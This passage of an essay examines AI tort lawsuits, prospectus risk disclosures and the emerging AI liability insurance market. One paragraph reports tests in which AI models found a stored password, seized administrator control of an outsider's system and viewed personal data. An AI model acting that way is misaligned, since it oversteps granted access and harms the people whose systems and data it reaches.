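Counts of AI tort suits vary by source and by what each source includes. In early November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2025) listed six products liability suits and six defamation suits in the United States. Within a week, seven more people or families had sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 19, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) describes a broader list, now kept by the law professor Ed Lee, that also covers suits over a defendant's use of AI software. A figure of more than 330 suits circulated in 2026, but it has no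 traceable list behind it, so readers cannot tell how many of those suits involved an AI developer.

The consulting firm J.S. Held had recorded 468 AI disputes by the end of September 2026, 115 of them filed that year (EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026)). That total is a poor measure of tort litigation, since J.S. Held (2026) reported in July that most of the disputes it had recorded were copyright and content-creator claims.

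A single event can also produce many suits. The Guardian (2026) reported that victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 new suits against OpenAI in one day, alleging that ChatGPT had induced the attack. That is five times the number of defamation suits against AI companies in the 2025 list.

No court appears to have awarded damages against an AI developer for impersonation, a false statement about a real person, or an agent's misconduct. Walters lost, Starbuck settled with Meta, and the actors' case against Lovo stopped when the company went bankrupt. The closest example is Jake Moffatt's award of about 812 Canadian dollars, which he won from an airline that used a chatbot, not from the chatbot's developer.

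Authors have done far better with copyright claims. Semafor reported in 2025 that a judge had given preliminary approval for Anthropic to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 pirated books. Copyright law lets authors claim fixed damages without proving what they lost, and Anthropic had a list of the files, so its lawyers could estimate how large a verdict might be. A voice actor or a defamed business usually has to prove each loss separately. The NO FAKES bill would set fixed damages, which could make a mass claim over cloned voices more like the authors' case.

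PYMNTS's *The First Big AI Legal Bill* (2026) found 17 AI legal matters in the financial filings of 10 companies. The company that incurred the first large legal cost was a plaintiff.

State governments may soon matter more than private plaintiffs. Florida had sued OpenAI by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that a large settlement with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media had made states more eager to sue. If so, a settlement may affect other companies partly by attracting new plaintiffs.

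### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must warn investors about what could hurt its business. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 26, 2026 prospectus to such risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that it could face claims for negligence, products liability and failure to warn over its models' answers, its autonomous agents, or customers' use of its technology. It also said that whether AI systems are products or services is an open question (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

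In a version that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents. It was also unsure when an agent's action legally binds the person or business using it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The first warning matters most to a business that uses Anthropic's agents, because the limits, if enforceable, could leave it paying for a flaw in the model.

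These warnings are weak evidence of deterrence. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to mention negligence claims even if such claims had never led it to change its testing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. That is a fair description, but a prospectus is meant to inform investors.

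The facts in the filing are more useful than the warnings. Almazora reports that Anthropic's models spent between 10 and 34 hours on real computer systems during the tests that went wrong. One found a stored password, took administrator control of an outsider's system, and viewed a person's personal data. A plaintiff could cite the 34-hour session to argue that Anthropic should have monitored its tests. Tort law gives a company a reason to omit such details, but a company selling shares can get into serious trouble for hiding important ones.

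Anthropic has since suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training. It also delayed training a new model for more than a month, though it said this was to protect its technology from theft. It warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors, and that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). Liability will change a release date only if it outweighs these commercial disadvantages.

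### How insurance could make companies more careful

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive that liability creates, depending on what the insurer knows. Suppose every victim of the voice-cloning company in the economic model sues and wins. Without the consent check, the company's clones cause 120 harms a year, leading to $2.4 million in claims. With the check, 20 harms remain, from customers with forged consent, and claims fall to $400,000.

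If an insurer can verify that a company runs the check, it can lower the company's premium from $2.4 million to $400,000, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The company then spends $400,000 on the check and saves $2 million on its premium. But if the insurer can't tell which of its customers run the check, and half of them do, it has to charge each one about $1.4 million. A company that drops the check then saves $400,000 and pays the same premium. An uninsured company that could pay its own claims would have kept the check.

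Insurers can get the information they need by inspecting what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 and now called HSB, sent engineers to examine customers' boilers because explosions were common and often preventable. An AI insurer could similarly test a model, examine a company's logs, or refuse to cover agents that can spend money without approval.

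Insurers can also exclude AI claims entirely. The company then bears the loss, which keeps a rich company careful. But if the company has as little money as Lovo, its victims have almost nobody to collect from.

Small companies most need outside checks, but they have little reason to buy enough insurance. A company with $250,000 in assets won't pay $2.4 million to insure its victims, which is a reason to make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes. Customers could also push some companies to buy it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that many businesses already refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. That pressure works on a company selling AI agents to banks, but not on one selling cheap voice clones to anonymous subscribers.

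### The insurance available in 2026

Many older business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may owe money for an AI claim it never considered when it priced the policy. Insurers call this "silent" exposure. Snape, in *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*, reports that HSB compares it to the early days of hacking claims. According to HSB, 74% of small businesses already use AI tools.

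Insurers have started excluding AI-related claims from these policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An insurer can exclude AI-related injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", or only the last of these. Personal and advertising injury is the part of a general business policy that covers defamation and some invasions of privacy, so even the narrower exclusion can remove cover for a false accusation in an AI-written advertisement.

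HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. HSB says the cover can pay for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that some general policies exclude. The cover includes defamation, privacy and copyright claims over AI-generated content, according to FinTech Global's *HSB targets AI exposure with new liability cover* (2026). HSB sells it through other insurers, which add it to their customers' business policies, subject to regulators' approval, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

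The HSB product helps victims collect from small deployers. It probably does less to make AI safer, because an insurer adding a small item to a bakery's policy is unlikely to test the chatbot on the bakery's website, and the bakery can't change the model. An insurer could influence developers by charging less to businesses that use safer models, but HSB announced no such discount.

Different mistakes by an AI agent may fall under different insurance policies. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li imagines an agent that leaks its own login details, which would fall under cyber insurance. Another sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which would fall under errors and omissions insurance, a type that covers professional mistakes. A company with only a general policy might have no cover for either.

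A few insurers tie coverage to testing. Armilla, a company that evaluates AI models, began offering insurance backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay if the model later performs much worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, publishes a safety standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and arranges insurance. Neither company appears to have released claims data showing that systems that pass its tests cause fewer losses.

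The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses. Semafor noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times the reported cover, and that Anthropic was paying part of its settlement with authors from its own funds.

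A shortage of insurance may strengthen deterrence for ordinary claims, since these companies can afford to pay and will bear the loss themselves. It also means that no outside insurer with billions of dollars at stake is inspecting their work. Anthropic has advertised for someone to run its insurance program and design other ways of transferring risk. It warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

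### Whether prices reflect how safe a system is

Insurance prices do not yet seem to depend much on how safe an AI system is. Insurers usually base prices on past claims, and very few claims have involved AI. Li considers it unsettled how to price coverage for agents at all, because agents can behave differently in the same situation and often leave too few records for anyone to reconstruct what happened. A company that keeps better logs could therefore get a discount, which would partly offset its incentive to keep poor ones.

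AI models also change faster than insurance does. Tracey-Lee Kus, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in 2026 that cyber insurers base their prices on historical claims and 12-month policy periods (Insurance Times). A business might switch models several times in those 12 months. Insurers may therefore learn little from claims over last year's model about how often its replacement will defame someone or break into a server.

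Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $13 million. If the businesses all use the same model and a single flaw would cause all the claims at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

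Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said in 2025 that insurers can't afford this kind of correlated loss and that there wasn't enough capacity yet for model providers. An insurer that offers cover has to charge for the possibility of a year with $1 billion in losses. Much of the premium therefore reflects how many other customers use the same model, and a business can't reduce that part by supervising its own agents more carefully.

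Abraham and Sharkey argue that the availability of insurance should inform how much liability courts impose for AI. They are right that uninsurable liability may bankrupt useful businesses. But insurers are waiting for verdicts before they set prices, so if courts waited for insurers, both could lack the information they need. Legislatures could avoid this by requiring modest insurance for the riskiest uses, such as selling voice clones to the public. Insurers would then have to collect claims data, which might show which precautions deserve a discount.
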